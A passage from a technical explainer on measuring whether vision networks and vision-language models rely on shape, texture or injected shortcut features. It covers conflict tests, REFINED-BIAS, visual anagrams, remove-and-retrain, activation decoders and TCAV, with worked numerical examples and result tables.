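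Kim and colleagues found evidence of this mixing. For each class, they compared how well networks recognised each feature in the conflict pictures with how well the networks recognised plain outlines and silhouettes. Success with the supposed shape feature correlated with success on outlines but not on silhouettes, so it reflected local contours more than the whole object. Success with the supposed texture feature was also related to success on the shape-only pictures.

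People found the textures hard to identify too. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the 2018 pictures. The participants named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. On a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. The people tested in 2018 may therefore have favored shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

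The way people answered may also have raised the human shape score. Participants in 2018 clicked on icons that showed the outlines of objects, and Burgert and colleagues argue that this could have steered them towards shape, especially when they were unsure. Tartaglini and colleagues had raised the same possibility. Burgert and colleagues avoided the problem in their own study by using buttons with written names. The objection applies only to the human score, since the networks never saw the icons.

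An injected feature can also combine more than one cue. If the horse's logo is a green star and the dog's is a red circle, a network that follows the logo may be using only its colour. Adding green circles and red stars to the test would show whether the network relies on colour or shape.

### What the ratio and the answer list hide

Shape bias is a ratio, so very different networks can have the same score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at using shape. In Wolff and Wolff's experiment, shrinking the object from 50% to 25% of its size raised shape bias from 87.7% to 89.1%, even though shape answers fell from 50% to 38%.

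The result also depends on which answers the test allows. Suppose a network's three highest-scoring labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and the test allows only "cat" and "dog". The test records "cat", although the network would normally have answered "rabbit". Restricting the labels changes both the number of usable answers and the ratio. For one ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 90% with all 1,000 ImageNet labels and 74% with the restricted list.

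Restricting the list makes sense for comparing networks with people, who also chose from 16 categories. *The Shape of Events* (2026) still uses this scoring, for nine versions of ResNet-34. But it doesn't show what a network would answer in ordinary use, so it is best to report results with both the restricted and the full list.

### REFINED-BIAS: one feature per picture

Kim and colleagues designed a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, to address these problems. Its 6,000 pictures come from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For the shape pictures, they cut out the object, blurred its surface and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they rearranged patches taken from inside the object, away from its edges.

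The test scores the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a shape preference, but the two sensitivities can still be read separately.

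The new pictures are easier to recognise. On average, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% for the 2018 pictures with all labels allowed. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and their agreement scores were 0.98 and 0.80.

These are some of the results, with the 2018 score, using the restricted list, for comparison:

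| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on 2018 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

The BagNet result is reassuring, because a network limited to tiny patches should do badly on shape. Adversarial training more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias on the 2018 pictures but lowered its sensitivity to both shape and texture. CMT-B, which combines convolutions with connections between distant parts of the picture, was the most sensitive to shape but had a shape bias of only 30% on the 2018 pictures.

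Kim and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of networks trained on very large picture collections. Every version they tried preferred shape on the new pictures, while the 2018 pictures gave no consistent result for OpenCLIP. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. This suggests that accurate networks use both, though the correlation doesn't show that sensitivity to either one makes a network more accurate.

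One argument for the new test is partly circular. Kim and colleagues consider it more valid because it shows higher shape preference after training methods that they expected to increase it, but the test is partly meant to establish whether those methods do so. The choice of categories also matters, because with less distinctive categories, none of the four kinds of training expected to increase shape preference had a significant effect. The results may therefore not apply to objects that people recognise by shape and texture together, such as cats.

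REFINED-BIAS also contains no conflicts, because each picture shows only one of the two features. A network can recognise two features about equally well and still favour one when they disagree. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models a picture, a text that contradicted it, and a question. InternVL3 answered 83% of questions correctly from the picture alone, and its answers matched the text 86% of the time when it had only the text. With both, it followed the picture 30% of the time and the text 57%. A Qwen3 model had similar scores for each source alone, 85% and 88%, but when given both it followed the picture 47% of the time and the text 42%.

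### Visual anagrams: the same pieces in a different order

Doshi and colleagues removed the rival texture in another way. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures have the same local texture, so a network has to use the arrangement to tell them apart.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures from nine animal categories. A network scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get about 1.2% of pairs right (1 in 81), and always giving the same answer for both pictures would score zero. A network can't raise its score just by paying less attention to texture, as it can in a conflict test.

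| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%, but they score very differently on this test. We can therefore infer little from ordinary accuracy about how well a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. The low BagNet scores suggest that a network can't solve the test just by examining the joins between neighbouring pieces.

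Training on stylized pictures raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. A network can therefore classify by shape more often when shape and texture conflict without getting much better at recognising whole objects. But the anagrams are generated paintings of nine animals, and some networks may do badly because the style is unfamiliar.

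### What winning a conflict means

A conflict test shows which feature determines the network's answer when two features point to different answers, at the strengths they had in the test. It doesn't measure how much of the network's ordinary accuracy depends on each feature. Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both draw this distinction.

Suppose the animal network labels 98% of photographs correctly when each has the right logo. With the wrong logo, it gives the label that matches the logo 70% of the time. It might still label 95% of photographs correctly with no logo. Removing the logo would then lower its accuracy by only three points, because the network can also recognise the animals.

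Conversely, even if the network never follows the logo when it conflicts with the animal, the logo may still determine the network's answer when the animal is hard to see, as the outline did in the earlier example of the blurred cat.

### Calibrating the test

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by first testing each feature alone. For the animal network, this means showing it animals without logos, and logos on pictures with none of the ten animals, such as landscapes. If it recognises 99% of the logos but only 80% of the animals, the logo has an advantage before the two are put in conflict. The experimenter can make the comparison more even by fading the logos until the network recognises only 80% of them too.

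Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal strength, because a network can give two correct answers with very different confidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is low when almost all the probability is on one answer. They made pictures and contradictory texts of varying difficulty, measured the model's uncertainty about each alone, and calculated:

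relative uncertainty = 2(H_text − H_picture) / (H_text + H_picture)

All six vision-language models tested followed the text less often as it became more uncertain relative to the picture. The relative uncertainty at which a model follows each source half the time shows its underlying preference. If H_text is 0.2 and H_picture is 0.6, relative uncertainty is −1. A model that is evenly split there favours pictures, because it follows the text as often as the picture only when the text is much less uncertain.

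This measure can reverse a conclusion drawn from the plain ratio. Qwen2-VL followed pictures more often than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of the pictures were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for pictures, since it followed them even when the text was considerably easier.

The experimenter should also repeat the conflict test at several strengths. Pan and colleagues did this with the Qwen3 model by blurring the pictures and leaving the text unchanged:

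| Blur | Correct from picture alone | In conflict: follows picture | Follows text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Light | 84% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Medium | 77% | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| Strong | 65% | 3% | 85% | 12% |

Medium blur lowered accuracy on the picture alone by only 8 points, but it lowered the share of answers that followed the picture by 33 points. A test at only one blur strength could have shown a slight preference for pictures or a strong preference for text, depending on the strength chosen.

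When the answer is a number, the features need to disagree only slightly. If a picture gives a value of 0.50, a text gives 0.60, and the model answers 0.57, the model has given the picture a weight of 0.30. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses this method, which comes from research on human perception. It calculates ideal weights from each model's errors with each source alone, giving more weight to the more reliable source. The models gave the picture average weights between 0.01 and 0.49, while the ideal weights were between 0.15 and 0.54.

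For an injected logo, the most important result is at the strength used in the training data, because the network learned from the logo at that strength. Results at other strengths show whether a slightly fainter or smaller logo would have changed the conclusion. At each strength, the experimenter should report how many answers followed the logo, the animal and neither, along with the list of allowed labels. If 620 of 1,000 answers follow the logo, 240 the animal and 140 neither, a reader can calculate that 72% of the answers that followed either the logo or the animal followed the logo. The 72% alone would not show whether the network had recognised either feature in most of the pictures.

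## Testing the trained network by removing a feature

A conflict test shows which of two features wins, but not how much of a network's ordinary accuracy depends on either. A removal test measures that more directly. The experimenter weakens or deletes one feature in the test pictures, keeps the labels, and calculates:

retained accuracy = accuracy after removal / accuracy before removal

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the network has retained 80% of it. With few classes, this ratio makes a network look less dependent on the feature than it is, because guessing alone earns some correct answers. In a two-class task, a network that falls from 95% to 72.5% retains 76%, although it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. When Burgert and colleagues compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they therefore subtract chance accuracy from both figures:

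corrected retained accuracy = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

In the two-class example, this gives (72.5 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 50%.

### Removing shape, texture and colour from photographs

Burgert and colleagues used removal tests to challenge the view that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and edited them in four ways:

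- to disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces;
- to disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide;
- to reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges;
- to remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

They checked the shape and texture edits with four measurements. Two measure texture, by how much brightness varies within small windows and how much fine detail the picture contains. The other two measure shape, by comparing the edges and the changes in brightness with those of the original picture. The table gives the average of each pair at typical settings, where 1 means no loss.

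| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffling, 6-by-6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Each edit mainly affected the feature it targeted. Shuffling removed 82% of the measured shape, but the bilateral filter removed only 48% of the measured texture.

Twenty people then saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, in only one of its versions, and chose from 16 written category names or a "not clear" button. The networks classified the same pictures. These are the shares of accuracy that people and some of the networks retained:

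| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP, vision transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

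Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mostly on local shape. Of the models tested, CLIP's results were closest to people's. The newer training recipe more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained when local shape was removed, so the architecture alone does not explain the standard network's large loss. But that recipe includes pasting blocks from one training picture into another, which may have made the training pictures more like the shuffled test pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training methods and test edits may affect their results.

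The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy without texture than without global shape, so the case against texture bias depends on the 6-by-6 shuffle. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) point out that shuffling pieces of a picture not only rearranges an object's parts but also breaks them up and adds high-contrast edges where the pieces meet.

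Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of those added edges by copying only the lines between shuffled pieces onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone cut ResNet-50's retained accuracy to 54%, while full shuffling cut it to 7%. The lines also interrupt some of the object's contours, so the drop to 54% is not due purely to the added edges. Still, a large part of the loss from shuffling may have little to do with the arrangement of the pieces.

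Farahat and colleagues avoided the artificial edges by shuffling activations inside the network. They trained a network whose units each respond to a small area of the picture, then trained a second network on those units' activations. Shuffling the activations between the two networks lowered accuracy most for sketches, less for ImageNet, and much less for photographs of animals. Swapping only neighbouring activations lowered accuracy far less, so most of the loss came from disrupting the overall arrangement.

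Farahat and colleagues also found large differences between ImageNet classes. When the first network's units covered 11 by 11 pixels, some classes kept 91% of their score after shuffling and others only 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected classes, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. Because these networks were built for the experiment, the results show what convolutional networks can learn about arrangement, not how much an ordinary ResNet-50 uses it. The differences are still a reason to report removal results by class.

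Burgert and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the network kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. In 88% of the classes, removing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture did. The loss from removing texture was almost twice as large as on the 800 selected photographs, perhaps because those were easy pictures in broad categories.

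The results also varied with the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images, using five datasets of each. For everyday photographs, disrupting shape did the most harm. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, except the one for chest X-rays, which were already grey. The networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than the others, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas.

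The main comparison used networks pretrained on ImageNet for the photographs but not for the other images. The overall pattern was broadly the same when the other networks were pretrained too, so the difference probably comes mainly from the images and the task.

### Matching the amount of damage

Jiang and colleagues object that a larger loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance on the removed feature, because one edit may destroy more of the information that distinguishes the categories. The human results fit this objection. People lost 24% of their accuracy to the 6-by-6 shuffle and only 2% to the texture filter. People may also rely on local shape, or the shuffled pictures may just be harder to recognise.

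When Jiang and colleagues shifted a picture sideways by five pixels, two edge-based measurements of shape fell sharply, even though the object was still perfectly recognisable. Because edge measurements can't reliably show whether an edit has made an object harder to recognise, the researchers propose a Semantic Degradation Index, which estimates how much harder an edit makes it to tell the categories apart.

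The calculation starts from wavelets, mathematical filters that measure coarse and fine patterns in each part of a picture. From the unedited pictures, Jiang and colleagues find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. Each picture i then has a position z_i in a space of at most 15 dimensions. If category k has n_k pictures with average position μ_k, and μ is the average over all pictures, then:

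S_B = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) ‖z_i − μ_k‖²

J = S_B / S_W

S_B is large when the categories are far apart, and S_W is large when the pictures within each category are spread out. The index compares J for the edited pictures with J for the originals:

SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_original

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

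Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to reduce texture, and grid distortion, which bends the picture, to disrupt shape. They applied each edit at many strengths and compared the results at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least as measured with these two edits.

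However, the earlier conclusion may have reversed largely because the shuffle and the bilateral filter were replaced with different edits, rather than because the damage was matched. At one representative setting of each edit, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse with blur than with distortion. ResNet-50, for example, retained 64.1% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Only EfficientNet did better with blur, retaining 75.5% compared with 72.7% under distortion. Calculating the index for the original edits would test this explanation more directly.

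The new edits don't separate shape from texture cleanly either. Blur also weakens contours, and at the representative setting it reduced one of the two shape measurements to 0.57. Distortion bends contours but keeps neighbouring points together, so a network that recognises short pieces of outline might still perform fairly well on distorted images. Both studies are compatible with a network that relies more on local detail, including pieces of contour as well as surface pattern, than on overall layout.

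Jiang and colleagues fit the index to the same 800 pictures they use to measure the damage, after summarising each picture by up to 512 numbers. With so many numbers and so few pictures, some of the apparent separation between categories probably comes from accidental details of those pictures. Some of the measured loss of category information could therefore be only a loss of those details. Fitting the index to a separate set of pictures would reduce this problem.

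The calculation also shrinks pictures from 224 to 128 pixels wide, which discards some of the fine detail that blur removes first. The index may therefore underestimate the damage from blur and make the networks look more reliant on texture than they are. Three other measures of category separation gave broadly similar trends, so the wavelet features are a bigger concern than the formula for J.

In both studies, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks lose accuracy when either shape or texture is damaged, and usually lose less when images are converted to greyscale. The studies do not establish whether shape or texture matters more, because the answer depends on how the images are edited and there is no generally accepted way to measure whether the two have been damaged equally.

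### Pictures unlike the training data

An experimenter who has added a logo can delete it completely, but no filter can completely remove texture. A network may also react to the edit itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect of covering parts of ImageNet photographs with black squares. ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its answers changed quickly even when the squares covered the least relevant parts first. Once the squares covered a quarter of the picture, most of its new answers had little to do with the original object.

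A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the experimenter has to fill in the deleted part. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and processes them as a set, so the experimenter can leave some out, as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains. When Jain and colleagues tested a vision transformer this way, it usually kept its original answer or gave a related one, even with large parts of the picture missing.

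Vision transformers lose this advantage if the experimenter paints the patches black instead of leaving them out. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A removal test could wrongly suggest that the network relied on those parts.

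Jain and colleagues reduced the problem in ResNet-50 by training it on pictures with half of the patches blacked out. Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation and leaves the original network unchanged. They train a small correction to the network's output scores so that its answers on blacked-out pictures match its answers on intact ones.

This correction could hide a network's reliance on the removed feature. Suppose only the dog pictures have a logo, and a network calls every dog a cat when the logo is missing. If the experimenter fits the correction to pictures without logos, the correction may learn to favour "dog" and compensate for the effect the test should measure. It would be safer to fit the correction to pictures with other areas covered and every logo visible.

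### When another feature takes over

A network may use a feature and still lose no accuracy when it is removed, as with the OR rule in the X-ray example. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) distinguishes necessary features, which change the prediction when altered, from sufficient features, which keep the prediction the same whatever the rest of the input contains. When a picture contains both a timestamp and a tumour, each is sufficient for the answer "cancer" under the OR rule, but neither is necessary.

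For this reason, the experimenter should remove the features separately and together. Suppose the animal network from the conflict test gives these results:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animal and logo | 98% |
| Animal only | 95% |
| Logo only, on a landscape | 96% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing the logo lowers accuracy by 3 points when the animal is present and by 86 points when it is absent. The average of these two losses, 44.5 points, is one summary of the logo's contribution. It is called the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. The four accuracies are more informative because many different sets of accuracies can give the same average.

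Real networks show similar redundancy. UrbanCars is a dataset of cars in which both the background and an accompanying object usually match the type of car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a standard ResNet-50 was 98.5% accurate on pictures like its training data. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background matched the wrong type of car and by 10.1 points when only the object did. When both did, it fell by 61.4 points, more than three times the sum of the separate losses. These tests replaced the usual background and object with misleading ones, and deleting them would probably reduce accuracy less. But the results show that testing one feature at a time can miss much of the features' combined effect.

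If removing a feature greatly reduces a network's accuracy and an equally disruptive control edit does not, that is good evidence that the network uses the feature. A small drop is weak evidence that it doesn't, because a photograph has too many features, some of them unknown, for an experimenter to test every combination.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures is to remove the feature from the training pictures too and train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed this method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to evaluate methods that rank pixels by importance. The experimenter replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour in both the training and test pictures, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy.

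Retraining can greatly change the result of a removal test. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures was only 0.5% accurate on the edited pictures, but one trained on similarly edited pictures was 63.5% accurate, compared with 76.7% on intact pictures. Most of the first network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the edited pictures, not from a lack of information in the remaining pixels.

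But the retrained network is a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Its accuracy shows whether the remaining features are enough to predict the label, not whether the original network used the removed feature. For example, Malhotra and colleagues trained a VGG-16 that relied almost entirely on one pixel added to the photographs, although the same kind of network can learn to classify them well without it. Someone who removed the pixel and retrained the network might wrongly conclude that the original network had not used it.

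A drop in performance after retraining is more informative. If the original network had not used the feature, its rule would still work after the removal, and a new network could in principle learn the same rule. A clear drop therefore suggests that the original network used something the experimenter removed. This reasoning fails if the edit also damages other features.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR), show that accuracy after retraining depends heavily on the shape of the deleted area. They removed 90% of each bird photograph before retraining. Accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered pixels and 5% when they removed a single rectangle, although they chose both at random, without any information about the original network. They also found that blurring an importance ranking before deleting the top pixels lowered accuracy after retraining in 76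 of 81 comparisons. By ROAR's standard, this makes the blurred rankings better, even though blurring can't add information about the network.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) likewise object that retraining lets a network learn redundant features that the original ignored. They propose keeping the pixels ranked as important, deleting the rest, and retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into scores for each label. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

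Retraining only the final layer keeps the tested network closer to the original. But the new layer can still use a feature that the earlier layers encode but the old final layer ignored. To find out what the original network used, the experimenter has to leave all of its weights unchanged and make the removal less disruptive.

### Choosing a replacement and a control

The best replacement for an injected logo is a neutral version that also appeared in the training pictures. For example, the experimenter could replace the logo with a plain grey badge on 10% of the training pictures in every class. The badge gives no information about the label, and the network learns to classify pictures that contain it. In the removal test, the experimenter replaces each logo with the badge.

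Including neutral versions in training changes what the network learns, because it has to classify those pictures by the animals. The test result therefore applies to a network trained with some neutral pictures, which may depend less on the logo than one trained without them. VGG-16 likewise depended less on the single pixel when some training pictures lacked it.

If the network was trained without a neutral version, the experimenter can test it on the original photographs, without the logos. These have no traces of editing, but they are not always neutral. A picture without a logo is unfamiliar if every training picture had one, and if only dogs had logos, the missing logo is evidence for "cat", so the removal test becomes a conflict test.

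Datasets made by pasting objects onto backgrounds allow similarly clean edits. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, rebuild these pictures, keeping the main object but removing or replacing the chosen background or accompanying object. They discard pairs of original and edited pictures if the removal failed or left conspicuous traces. They also measure how much the network's score for its original answer falls, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

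The experimenter also needs a control edit of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture. Suppose accuracy is 98% on intact pictures, 71% when a grey badge replaces the logo, and 96% when the logo stays and the badge covers an equal area of background. The edit itself then accounts for about 2 of the 27 points lost, leaving about 25 for the logo. If the logo is in a corner, the control should be in another corner, since a badge in the middle might cover the animal.

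The results of Song and colleagues suggest that the control should match the removed area in shape as well as size. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), they compared masks over supposed shortcuts with random masks, and found that random masks on a fine 56-by-56 grid sometimes caused much larger losses than those on a 16-by-16 grid. A badly matched control could therefore hide or exaggerate the logo's effect.

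Counting how many answers change also helps, because an edit can correct some answers while making others wrong. If, out of 1,000 answers, replacing the logo makes 150 correct ones wrong and 120 wrong ones correct, accuracy falls by only 3 points, even though at least 270 answers have changed. If the control edit changes only 20 answers, the network clearly uses the logo.

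## Looking for the feature inside the network

Conflict and removal tests require the experimenter to edit one feature of a picture without changing the others, which is hard for features such as texture. Researchers can also leave the picture unedited and examine the network's activations. This can show where the network encodes a feature and, with further steps, whether its later layers use it.

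### What a decoder can read

To train a decoder, an experimenter freezes the network's weights, passes labelled pictures through it and records the activations of one layer. The decoder then learns to predict the feature from those activations alone. The decoder is usually linear, so if it succeeds on new pictures, the layer must already encode the feature in an easily readable form.

A decoder trained to read a feature from a layer has its own weights, which differ from those of the network's later layers. Suppose a layer has two activations: a₁, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and a₂, which is 1 when the picture has a logo and 0 otherwise. A decoder can read the logo perfectly from a₂, but if the network computes its score for "dog" as 2a₁ + 0a₂, the logo has no effect on that score.

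Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found a milder version of this in real networks. They trained linear decoders to classify either the shape or the texture in the 2018 conflict pictures from the activations of networks trained on ImageNet. With 16 categories, chance accuracy was 6.25%. The table compares the decoders' accuracy with the networks' own answers.

| Network and layers | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Network answers by shape | Network answers by texture |
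|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

A decoder using ResNet-50's activations could name the shape in two thirds of the pictures, but the network's own output matched the shape in fewer than one in six.

Some of this gap arises because the decoder trained on conflict pictures, while the network had seen only photographs. The test also made shape fairly easy to decode. For each test set, the researchers held out one of the ten shape photographs and one of the three textures in each category, and tested on every picture made from either. About three quarters of the test pictures therefore had an outline that the decoder had already seen with another texture.

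Shape became harder to decode near the output. In AlexNet, decoding accuracy for shape fell through the final layers, while accuracy for texture rose. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell when the network averaged its activations over the whole image, which discards their positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove information about shape.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a layer encodes each feature. They repainted photographs in different textures and made two kinds of pairs. A shape pair was the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair was two different objects in the same texture. For each unit i in the last stage of ResNet-50, they calculated the correlation between its activations for the two pictures, a and b, over many pairs:

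ρ_i = Cov(z_i^a, z_i^b) / √(Var(z_i^a) Var(z_i^b))

A unit that responds to outlines should have similar activations for both pictures in a shape pair, and so a high shape correlation. The researchers added up the correlations for each feature and used the totals to divide the layer's 2,048 units among shape, texture and everything else. They assigned 349 units to shape and 692 to texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, they assigned 536 to shape and 477 to texture.

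These numbers are estimated shares of a layer and don't identify specific units. By the same method, a BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide has 276 shape units, although it can't detect an object's outline. Most of ResNet-50's 349 shape units may therefore reflect short pieces of contour or the formula itself. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on their choices and consider comparisons between networks more reliable. Even if a unit responds to shape, it may not affect the network's answer.

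### Vision-language models and their own encoders

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into activations, and a language model, which writes the answer. A projection between them converts the encoder's activations into a form the language model can process. Researchers can therefore compare the information they can read from the encoder with the whole model's answers.

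Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, did this with encoders whose weights stayed the same when they became part of a larger model. In one task, a dot marks a place in one picture, and the model has to say which of four lettered dots marks the same place in another picture of the scene. For the direct readout, the researchers compared the encoder's activations at the dots and chose the most similar, which required no training. They also put the questions to the full model with a blank picture. These are the results for the encoder DINOv2:

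| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Judge which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match an art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The full model did little better with the picture than without it, and sometimes worse. The readout generally still worked on activations deep inside the language model, so the information had reached the language model. Retraining the language model on 5,000 examples of a task usually helped more than retraining the encoder or the projection.

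The readout had an advantage in the matching tasks, though, because the researchers gave it the positions of the dots, while the full model had to find the dots and their letters itself. The full model might be able to compare the right details but fail to locate dot B. The blank-picture test shows that the pictures contributed little to the answers, but it doesn't show which step failed.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found a similar gap when they asked models to name dog breeds. For the model LLaVA-1.5, a linear decoder was 91.9% accurate on the encoder's activations and 88.7% after the projection, but only 25.9% on the language model's output activations. The model's written answers were 19.9% accurate. By the output, the information was either gone or no longer in a form a linear decoder could read.

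Their decoders had learned the breeds from labelled photographs, while dog breeds made up only 0.17% of the examples used to tune LLaVA's projection and language model together. The model may have encoded the differences between breeds without learning which name went with which breed. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) supports this explanation. Vision-language models did better on things with names than on things without them, even when decoders found enough information about both. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap.

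Other experiments show that the language model can make good use of visual information. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual activations of three models built on CLIP and found that the language model could largely compensate. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, highlighted the parts of the picture that a model's deeper layers attended to. This improved accuracy in four families of models without any training, so those models had been underusing information they already had. The experiment is better evidence of underuse than a decoder's accuracy, because it changed the models' own answers.

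### Moving the activations along a feature's direction

To test feature use from inside the network, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues do this with very small changes in their method, TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", they train a linear decoder to separate the activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the decoder's boundary and points towards the striped side.

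For each zebra picture x, they calculate how fast the network's zebra score, h, changes as the activations f(x) move along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = share of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0

A score of 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for every zebra picture. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so the researchers typically train the vector 500 times, each time against different random pictures. They accept the result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. A related check compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures.

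TCAV can produce a false positive in the two-activation network. Suppose the experimenter trains the logo's vector on dogs with logos and cats without them. The logo and the dog always occur together in these pictures, so the decoder's direction mixes the two equally, giving v = (0.71, 0.71). The gradient of the dog score is (2, 0), so S is about 1.4 for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 1, although the network doesn't use the logo. Repeating the training with other random cats would not help if the logo examples were still all dogs. If logos were equally common on dogs and cats, the vector would be (0, 1) and S would be 0.

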